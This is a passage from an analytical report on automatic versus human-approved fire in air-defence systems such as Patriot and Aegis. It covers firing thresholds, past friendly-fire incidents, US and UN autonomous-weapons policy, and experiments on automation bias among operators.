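Simulations have not shown that one method is always better. Leung and Wu (2000), in *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer target identification for radar surveillance*, applied both to the same measurements of IFF, elevation, speed and acceleration. *A comparison on information fusion methods for air target identification* (2005) tested both against a simple heuristic and fuzzy set theory, in which an object can belong partly to several categories. The fuzzy method did best in that simulation. Such rankings depend on the simulated aircraft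 and on the values the researchers assign to each source, so they are of little help in choosing a method for a battery facing one missile among thousands of aircraft.

Belief functions are difficult to use in deciding whether to fire because they give a range, while the threshold F ÷ (F + M) requires a single probability. If belief in a missile is 10% and its plausibility is 60%, a threshold of 25% falls within the range, and the theory alone does not determine whether to fire. The commander needs another rule, such as using the midpoint of the range, which reintroduces an assumption much like a base rate.

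A Bayesian can handle uncertainty about the base rate by trying a range of values. Suppose planners know only that friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by between 100 and 10,000 to one. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, then give a probability between 50% and 99% that the track is a missile. That whole range is above a 25% threshold, so the crew can act without knowing the base rate more precisely. If the second report is a copy of the first, the range is 1% to 50%, which spans the threshold. The crew then needs a better estimate of the base rate or evidence from a source that does not share the first radar's errors.

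## Deciding what the weapon may do without a person

Commanders usually decide well before a track appears whether the computer may fire based on its own classification of the track or must wait for a person. They do this by choosing the system's mode, giving standing orders on when crews may fire, and limiting what the computer may shoot at and where.

### From label to launch

A hostile label leads to a recommendation in semi-automatic mode and to a launch in automatic mode. The computer can assign labels by itself in both modes, so a crew that approves every shot may still rely on labels that no person has examined.

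Weapons control orders state how sure a crew must be of a track's identity before it fires. US and NATO forces use three.

| Order | Tracks the crew may fire at | Effect on an unknown track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any track not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons hold | None, except in self-defence or on a direct order | The crew holds fire unless the track is attacking it |

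Commanders can give different orders for different types of target, such as weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft. If the computer then mislabels an unknown aircraft as a ballistic missile, the stricter order no longer protects the aircraft.

The right of self-defence applies under all three orders, because a crew under attack may have no time to ask for permission to fire. But the label is often the crew's only evidence of an attack, as when Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

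Automatic fire can have its own, narrower limits. For example, a commander might allow it only for the next ten minutes, and only against tracks that are labelled as ballistic missiles, are moving faster than 800 metres per second and will land within 5 km of the base.

Some of these limits protect friendly aircraft much better than others. Suppose radar interference makes an aircraft appear to fall at 1,000 metres per second. The false speed makes the system label the aircraft a missile and also satisfies the speed limit, so that limit gives no extra protection. The predicted landing point comes from the same false data and may be wrong too. A time limit or a cap on the number of shots still works, because neither depends on radar data.

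### Patriot and Aegis

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer nearly the same choices. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of conditions under which the computer acts by itself.

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person assigns the identity | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer assigns the identity | Automatic identification mode | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
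| The computer recommends and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

An Aegis crew can switch on each of the three identification doctrines separately. The IFF doctrine queries every track in a chosen area. The Identification doctrine assigns an identity based on location, speed, course and IFF. The Drop-Track doctrine removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter, which keeps the screen readable but could hide a real object, as NORAD's speed filters did.

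The two services use these similar machines very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. Critics told CSET's sources that the Army's training relied on rote drills and gave soldiers little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

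The Navy prefers people to decide. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. But it adds that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This is also a fixed rule, and it is dangerous where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber hostile ones.

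Keeping a person in the decision has not reliably prevented false engagements in the Army or the Navy. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. It quotes a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In 1988, the crew of the Navy's Vincennes overrode correct data. In December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, the Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly jets.

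CSET also writes that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The Navy's inquiry supports only the narrower claim that the computer showed the airliner climbing and never attached a military IFF reply to it.

These cases do not show which service's approach is safer, because the Army and Navy face different targets and nobody has published how many hours each system has spent in each mode or how many friendly aircraft flew past it. CSET concludes only that both approaches carry risks and that a service should match its policies to the mission.

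### Attacks too fast for a crew

The case for automatic fire is strongest in a saturation attack, where so many missiles arrive together that a crew cannot deal with them one by one. The campaign group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx among the weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets without a person. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at very short range. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 2 km in less than seven seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late.

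In a hypothetical attack, eight ballistic missiles appear 60 km from a longer-range battery, closing at 1,000 metres per second. The battery's interceptors fly at the same speed and must hit the missiles at least 15 km away. The missiles reach that distance after 45 seconds, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within 30 seconds.

If labelling takes ten seconds and each approval takes five, the crew can approve launches against only four of the eight missiles in time. If each launch has an 80% chance of a hit, the battery stops 3.2 missiles on average. In automatic mode, a battery that can launch every two seconds fires at all eight in time and stops an average of 6.4.

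The crew could also approve the eight tracks as a group, so that one five-second human decision would cover the whole salvo. But the group could include a friendly aircraft wrongly given the same label, and the crew would have no time to look at each track.

### Crowded friendly skies

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation in 2003 was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but judged it a poor match for Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying and Patriot engaged a ballistic missile only once every three days on average.

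The Board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. But it criticised the Army for accepting the risks of a fast, automatic procedure in a campaign that seldom needed the speed. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

It also expected future conflicts to be harder, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. This makes the choice of mode more difficult. Heavier attacks would strengthen the case for automatic fire, but if aircraft are also targets, correctly classifying a friendly aircraft as an aircraft no longer protects it as it would have in Iraq.

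Pilots' fear of Patriot created another danger. An American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, which the Board counted as a third friendly-fire incident. Patriot radars repeatedly locked on to allied aircraft, according to an article in Trench Art that draws on a history by Benjamin Lambeth. To break the lock, some pilots released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called for help.

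The day after the Tornado shootdown, an F-16 pilot near Najaf fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The missile destroyed the radar's antenna but hurt nobody. Another F-16 pilot said the strike at least left one fewer radar to target them. The Air Force said the pilot who fired had not known the radar was American.

Trench Art reports that after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF. Such a ban would not have prevented a false engagement that a crew approved by hand. It would have mattered more for the F/A-18 if CNA is right that the system fired by itself.

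### When to switch modes

The choice between modes depends on how many extra missiles automatic fire would stop and how many extra friendly aircraft it would hit. Let a be the number of attacks expected per hour and s the extra missiles that automatic fire stops in each. Let n be the number of friendly flights per hour, e the share that the computer mislabels as missiles, and r the share of those errors that a crew would catch before firing. With the costs F and M from the firing threshold, automatic mode is better when

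a × s × M > n × e × r × F.

In the invented attack, s is 6.4 − 3.2 = 3.2. If M is 300, the benefit of automatic mode is 3.2 × 300 = 960 per attack. If there are 40 flights an hour, one wrong label per 1,000 flights, a crew that catches half the errors, and F is 100, the expected loss from automatic mode is 40 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 an hour. Automatic mode is therefore better if such attacks come more often than once every 960 / 2 = 480 hours, or 20 days. With one wrong label per 10,000 flights, the threshold is once every 200 days.

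If missiles arrive singly and the crew has time to approve each launch, s is zero and automatic mode has no advantage, however long the war lasts. Iraq in 2003 was probably closer to this case than to the eight-missile attack. If the crew approves every recommendation without checking it, r is zero, and switching to semi-automatic mode won't make friendly aircraft any safer until the crew has better training or better evidence.

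A commander can avoid most of the loss by switching to automatic mode only when another sensor reports a launch. Ten minutes in that mode exposes about seven flights, for an average loss of 0.33. Even if only one warning in 100 came before a real attack, the average gain would be 9.6. This requires reliable warnings and a crew that can change modes within seconds.

The number of incoming tracks should not by itself trigger the switch to automatic mode, because a radar fault or interference can fill the screen with false missiles. A safer rule would require both a report from a sensor that does not share the battery's errors and more tracks than the crew can approve in time. Automatic mode should also end after a set period unless someone renews it.

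A commander has good reason to return to semi-automatic mode when the IFF is faulty, the data link is broken, the alignment is doubtful, or a group of friendly aircraft is about to cross the area. If a real salvo arrives while the IFF is down, the commander has to clear friendly aircraft from the area or accept a greater risk to them. It is much easier to plan for this before the attack than to improvise during it.

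Switching to automatic mode can also cause the weapon to fire, as it did in CNA's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Automatic mode applies immediately to every track already labeled hostile, so a crew should resolve doubtful labels before changing modes, or exclude those tracks from automatic fire.

ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service, and wants certification before the government awards a contract. The 2003 ban shows that commanders can change who makes the decision in the middle of a war. But they could not give crews new displays or better track-matching software as quickly, so ARI's argument holds for the evidence people use to decide.

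### How automatic fire changes the harm

Operators have less time to object to a wrong label in automatic mode. Suppose the computer launches a missile four seconds after it assigns a label, and an operator needs three seconds to notice the label and five more to find that it contradicts the flight plan. The objection comes four seconds after launch. Some systems let the crew destroy a missile in flight, which would give them up to 21 more seconds in the example of the aircraft 60 km away, but may give them no extra time at shorter range.

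Automatic fire can also repeat a mistake quickly. Even the 40 seconds between the Gettysburg's two launches were too short for the rest of the strike group to intervene. A computer can launch a second interceptor as soon as the first one misses, and can engage every other aircraft that meets the same conditions. If the system needed the crew's approval after two launches, it could not make a third mistaken launch on its own, but the crew would also have to approve the third launch in a real attack.

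Software errors are also likely to occur together. Suppose four friendly aircraft return in turn on the same descent, and the computer mislabels one flight in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of mislabeling all four would be one in a trillion. But if the shape of the descent causes the error, all four can be mislabeled. The average number of errors over many flights could be the same in both cases, but errors with a shared cause are more likely to destroy several aircraft in one incident.

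In 2003, a rule that was too broad at one Patriot unit could be too broad at every other unit in the theatre with the same software and settings. Human crews also make shared mistakes, particularly if they have all practised the same drills. However, engineers can correct a software fault everywhere with one update, provided someone recognises that the problem is not just local.

### The laws of war

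The main written rules on choosing targets are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

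Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action must presume that it is not.

These rules have gaps when applied to air defence. Article 49 limits most of them to fighting that may affect civilians on land. Article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This provision best fits a warship firing at an airliner over open water.

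The presumption about objects also fits a case like the Vincennes badly. It helps when a crew knows that an aircraft is an airliner but suspects it is being used for military purposes. The Vincennes crew misidentified the aircraft, and identification falls under the duty to verify.

The treaty does not quantify the doubt that triggers its presumptions, so it does not provide a firing threshold. On ratifying the treaty in 1998, Britain stated that the presumptions apply only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and do not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty. Under the July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

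In automatic mode, nobody verifies each track, so the commander must meet much of the duty to verify targets when setting the mode. To do that, the commander needs to know how often the system is wrong, what civilian traffic will cross the area, and whether the limits set on the weapon exclude that traffic. The duty to cancel an attack also requires someone who can see contrary evidence and stop the weapon in time. None of these rules protects a friendly fighter aircraft from its own side, because it is not a civilian object. Rules of engagement and national weapons policy protect it instead.

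### US policy on autonomous weapons

The US policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. If operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, the system is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although the computer may find, identify and rank them.

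Patriot in automatic mode fits the operator-supervised definition, as long as the crew can intervene in time. In semi-automatic mode it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition sets no minimum time or evidence for the operator's decision, so it covers both a careful check and a three-second approval. Other parts of the directive address that difference by requiring training and displays that trained operators can readily understand.

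The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must complete engagements within the time and area that the commander intended; if they cannot, they must stop or get the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary can waive this when there is an urgent military need.

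Much air defence is exempt from that senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. A battery guarding an air base against missiles clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that "static defense of installations" covers one that moves forward to protect advancing troops, as in the Karbala Gap. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt system outside its permitted purposes.

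The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so it still applies when the system mislabels an object. If a system defending a base mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and fires on it, the result is an "unintended engagement". The directive calls for reducing such engagements to an acceptable level, but states that this does not mean minimizing the risk by never firing. The firing threshold reflects the same balance between two kinds of error.

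The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Donald Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, and the provisions described here are those of January 2023. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for reliable and controllable systems, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

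Analysts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. CSIS wants the definition to treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system itself. Software that labels tracks for several weapons might then need its own review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

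### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It asks states to limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may engage, how long and over what area it may operate, and how many engagements it may carry out by itself. Air-defence commanders already use such limits, so the draft would mainly make existing good practice a common expectation.

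The December 2025 draft was not final; UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists a June 2026 version. States disagreed about its legal weight. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to human judgement and control in the group's final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

The member states met in Geneva for a week in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding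 (Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026)).

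## Checking the label before firing

Rules that keep a person in the decision assume the person can tell when a label is wrong. An operator who sees only a red symbol marked "anti-radiation missile" has no more information than the computer and can only accept the label or guess. To check the label, the operator needs other evidence and enough time to use it.

### What a person can add

Some evidence never reaches the computer, such as a pilot's radio call that a damaged aircraft is taking a short cut home. The crew can also check the flight schedule, count the friendly aircraft still in the air, or call a unit observing the object on radar from another direction. Even a short delay before firing can help, as the RAF board found in the case of the Tornado over Kuwait.

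But a person checking labels can also reject a true one. Suppose a battery receives 13 missile alarms, of which nine are real and four come from friendly aircraft, roughly the mix in the Iraq example with one error per 10,000 flights. Suppose also that a false engagement counts as 100 units of harm, a missed threat counts as 300, and every shot hits. Without a check, the crew destroys four aircraft, for a total of 400 units. If a check saves three of the aircraft but makes the crew dismiss one real missile, the total is still 400, with 100 from the remaining aircraft and 300 from the missile, so the check has not reduced the harm.

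With A false alarms and T real ones, a check is worth making if

A × r × F > T × w × M,

where r is the share of false alarms it catches and w is the share of real threats it wrongly rejects. A check that catches three-quarters of the false alarms in this example must wrongly reject fewer than one missile in nine.

Untrained people working without an aid can fall well short of that standard. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, asked 35 civilians, mostly students, to sort simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting suspicious features. Each 12-minute run had 30 vessels whose features changed twice, which left about eight seconds per assessment. Accuracy averaged 81%, and most mistakes rated a vessel as less threatening than it was. Participants correctly labelled only 60% to 75% of the suspect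 vessels, depending on the run, and usually called the others uncertain. A missile crew that held fire on everything it labelled uncertain would let many real threats through.

### What the display has to show

Operators can question a label more easily if the display shows why the computer assigned it. For example, the invented wide envelope for anti-radiation missiles covers speeds of 200 to 1,000 metres per second and dives of 4 to 60 degrees. For an aircraft descending at 5.2 degrees and 220 metres per second, the screen could show both measurements beside their limits, with the note "also fits an aircraft descending to land". The operator would see at once that the track only just met the rule.

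The display must also show the equipment's state. A design standard from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, requires automated systems to alert users when the automation has failed or degraded and to warn them if they select a potentially unsafe mode. Such a warning could have mattered in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2 April 2003.

The Army psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby to get a "second look" before firing, but the system stayed in automatic mode. When a ballistic missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.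 The screen should have shown that readying the launchers would fire a missile at that track.

In his opinion piece *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic recommends that displays also show how well calibrated a classifier's confidence is and which signatures nobody has verified. Both are useful, but a crew cannot read a page of these details in ten seconds. The main screen could show the best evidence against the label in one line and put the rest on a second screen.

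### Fitting the checks into 240 seconds

In the example of the object 60 km away, the computer and an operator decide the object's type after 40 seconds. The crew then spends 50 seconds doing identity checks one after another. If four people start checking at the same time, they can do more checks in less time. The durations below are illustrative.

| Person | Check | Seconds | What would cast doubt on a missile label |
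|---|---|---|---|
| Radar operator | Compares speed, height and path with the label | 10 | The track climbs, or barely meets the rule |
| IFF operator | Questions the track and a known friend | 10 | The track replies, or neither aircraft does |
| Plans operator | Searches the schedule, the data link and the count of aircraft still due | 20 | A friendly flight is due on this route |
| Radio operator | Calls the aircraft and a neighbouring unit | 30 | The pilot answers, or the other radar shows an aircraft |

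One person would need 70 seconds for these checks, but four people finish in 30, including a call to another unit. The object is still 42.5 km away when they finish, which is 20 seconds earlier than in the original schedule.

If the last interceptor must hit the object at least 5 km from the battery, the crew can also delay the first launch from the original 135 seconds to 190 seconds and still have two shots. The first interceptor reaches the object 10 km from the battery at 200 seconds, the crew takes 15 seconds to judge the result, and the second reaches it 5 km from the battery at 220 seconds. The crew therefore has up to 55 extra seconds to deal with an unanswered call or a disagreement about the label.

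If the object is instead an aircraft that can release a missile from 30 km away, the parallel checks end only 20 seconds before the last moment to launch, so someone still has to delegate part of the decision in advance. For a ballistic missile that covers the whole 60 km in a minute, there is probably time for only the two ten-second checks.

Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The RAF board put it at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

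Parallel checks also need enough people. In 2003, two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements, so one of them would have had to do several of these checks one after another.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

American Patriot crews fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, found that rate of friendly fire unacceptable. He described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate their lack of vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation".

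Hawley led the study, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. During the summer and autumn of 2004, his team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and observed Patriot training and operations. Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, not to have them reconstructed again. The team briefed him in October 2004. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) then set out the wider research on the problems people have supervising automated systems.

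**The causal model**

The team's explanation begins with Patriot's designers, who automated much of the work and left operators to deal with whatever the computer could not handle. The designers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. As designers added more automation over 25 years, the operators gradually became supervisors of a computer, but the Army did not adapt its training, procedures or staffing to that role.

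Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, developers did not fully address these faults, and operator training and battle procedures never covered them. Users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and Patriot units had developed a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

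Training reinforced the habit of accepting the label. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it reliably, and evaluators judged them on the same routines. If the label is correct in every drill, operators can work fastest by never questioning it.

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery's control station and the battalion's coordination centre. Its board of inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In the team's model, all these conditions led to automation bias. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

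**What two cases can show**

Two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements are too few to give a reliable rate. If every engagement had the same independent chance of being friendly fire, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 2% to 52%. The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 in 92, or about 2%. The risk to pilots is easier to judge from the 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot shot down one aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties.

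It is also impossible to tell from the two cases which cause mattered most. Trust in the system and poor training were problems throughout the air-defence branch, yet most of the roughly 60 Patriot units did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. Other factors, such as a failed transponder or a misleading flight path, must help explain why these crews did. The team had no comparison group of better-trained crews facing the same tracks.

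Explanations written after an accident can also make it look more predictable than it was. That is less of a concern here because Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls a senior specialist from the Army's inquiry telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But this is Hawley's own recollection, and he was assessing an organisation that had ignored his advice.

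**What changed afterwards**

The project recommended that soldiers make the real firing decisions and that the Army develop more expert crews. A month later, the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations, including training with "unbriefed surprises". The Army, acknowledging that two people in a van were no longer enough, then tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. It modelled the center on the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fights.

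By 2017, Hawley saw real but limited progress. He thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added more oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now taught operators to query the system for evidence that supported or contradicted a label.

However, the Army had not made training much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and similar mistakes recurred in tests that departed from the script. This is one well-placed insider's judgement, and it is almost ten years old.

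### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion, the opposite problem, leads a person to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Most of the experiments below test what people do with a recommendation, so they provide little evidence about what people do when the machine fails to alert them.

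Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

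Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, while harder images raised it by 3.5.

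These figures measure how readily people change their minds, which is not always a mistake. During practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can hardly do a task has good reason to take advice, so the study is weak evidence about trained operators.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the civilians did so 9.0% of the time.

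Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the share of wrong advice that people followed was roughly twice as high. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated this share at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%.

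Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. If half the rounds contained correct advice, people would have rejected about nine-tenths of it. The count appears to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Australian trainee officers paid even less attention to a machine's labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed each trainee 12 video clips of a person who might be armed, with a correct label, a wrong label or no label on the screen. The trainee then chose whether to shoot. The labels had no statistically significant effect on 54 trainees who saw clear video or on another 27 who saw darker, blurred video.

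In one set of clear clips, participants made the right decision about a person in military clothing holding a rifle an estimated 94% of the time, whether the label was right or wrong. When the person held an oddly shaped camera instead, the figure fell to 32%, because most participants fired. Correct labels would have been very useful for the camera clips, but the study did not test separately whether they helped. The second group was also too small to rule out sizeable effects. In one set of blurred clips, estimated accuracy was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

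Both 2026 studies tested future officers rather than experienced operators. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 French student military pilots with 37 operational pilots. In a simulated ground-attack mission, the pilots chose between information from a human and information from an AI, each with a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. When the stated reliabilities were equal, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots did so more strongly.

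These results show that people do not always defer to machines. But all the participants in the aircraft and video experiments could look at the object themselves. An air-defence operator often sees only a symbol drawn by the computer, and so has less reason to disagree with it.

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a military system may be right thousands of times in a row. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore understate the bias of a crew that has seen correct labels for months.

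### Training, displays and the right to stop

If the computer mislabels one flight in 10,000, an operator may never see a mistake before one that matters. Exercises therefore have to include many more wrong labels than real operations do. Ruzic recommends giving trainees plausible but wrong recommendations, and Hawley wants "tough cases" that extend their understanding of the system. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) develops the project's advice on training for the Army.

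There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Marchand and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's advice. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues write that the skill of supervising automation remains largely unaddressed in air and missile defence, where most relevant research concerns equipment design. A crew that sees a wrong label in every training exercise may also start to reject correct ones. Instructors should therefore record both the false labels a crew catches (r) and the true ones it rejects (w).

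Showing operators the reasons for a label helps only if they can check them. In their review of earlier research, Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs prompt users to verify a recommendation independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A screen that displays "missile, because it is moving like a missile" would probably do more harm than good.

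Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose tools that deliberately add friction to a decision. One uses "defeaters", a philosophical term for evidence that undermines a belief. If a track is labelled a missile, a defeater might be a friendly flight due on the same route. Friction takes time, so the software could add it only when a track barely meets a classification rule or its sources disagree.

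**A second independent source** is the best protection against an error that everyone looking at the same screen would share. But a strict rule requiring one also prevents the crew from firing whenever that source is missing. In the example with nine missiles and four aircraft, a rule that would stop 95% of the false engagements is worth adopting only if the second source confirms at least 86% of the real missiles in time. Where batteries have weak communications, commanders could require a second source for slow tracks and exempt the fastest ones.

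In April 2003, after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission from an Air Force controller, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request permission. No more missiles came within the batteries' range, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

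If anyone on watch can call a cease-fire, a junior sailor who recognises a friendly aircraft can stop a launch without first persuading three superiors. Suppose six people each have a 30% chance of noticing a wrong label. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%. But if each also has a 3% chance of wrongly stopping fire at a real missile, at least one will do so about 17% of the time.

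The benefit is smaller when all six rely on the same screen, and Marchand and colleagues review research that found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A pause that ends automatically would limit the harm from a false call. In the 240-second example, a 15-second pause still leaves time for two shots, but against a ballistic missile it could use up the only chance to fire.

A call also has to reach someone who will act on it, which did not happen in time on the Gettysburg. The order should stop further launches immediately and, if the weapon allows it, destroy any missile already in flight, as Patriot operators can. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battalion's fire because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. A clear rule and regular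 practice would make it easier to decide in the few seconds available.

### When the check is a formality

Critics of human control argue that a person with a few seconds to approve a shot is there mainly to take the blame. The title of *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, alludes to this concern. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that systems designed to reduce mental effort can encourage people to hand over their judgement as well. Hawley has seen developers satisfy the requirement for human control with little more than a "warm body" at the console. He considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

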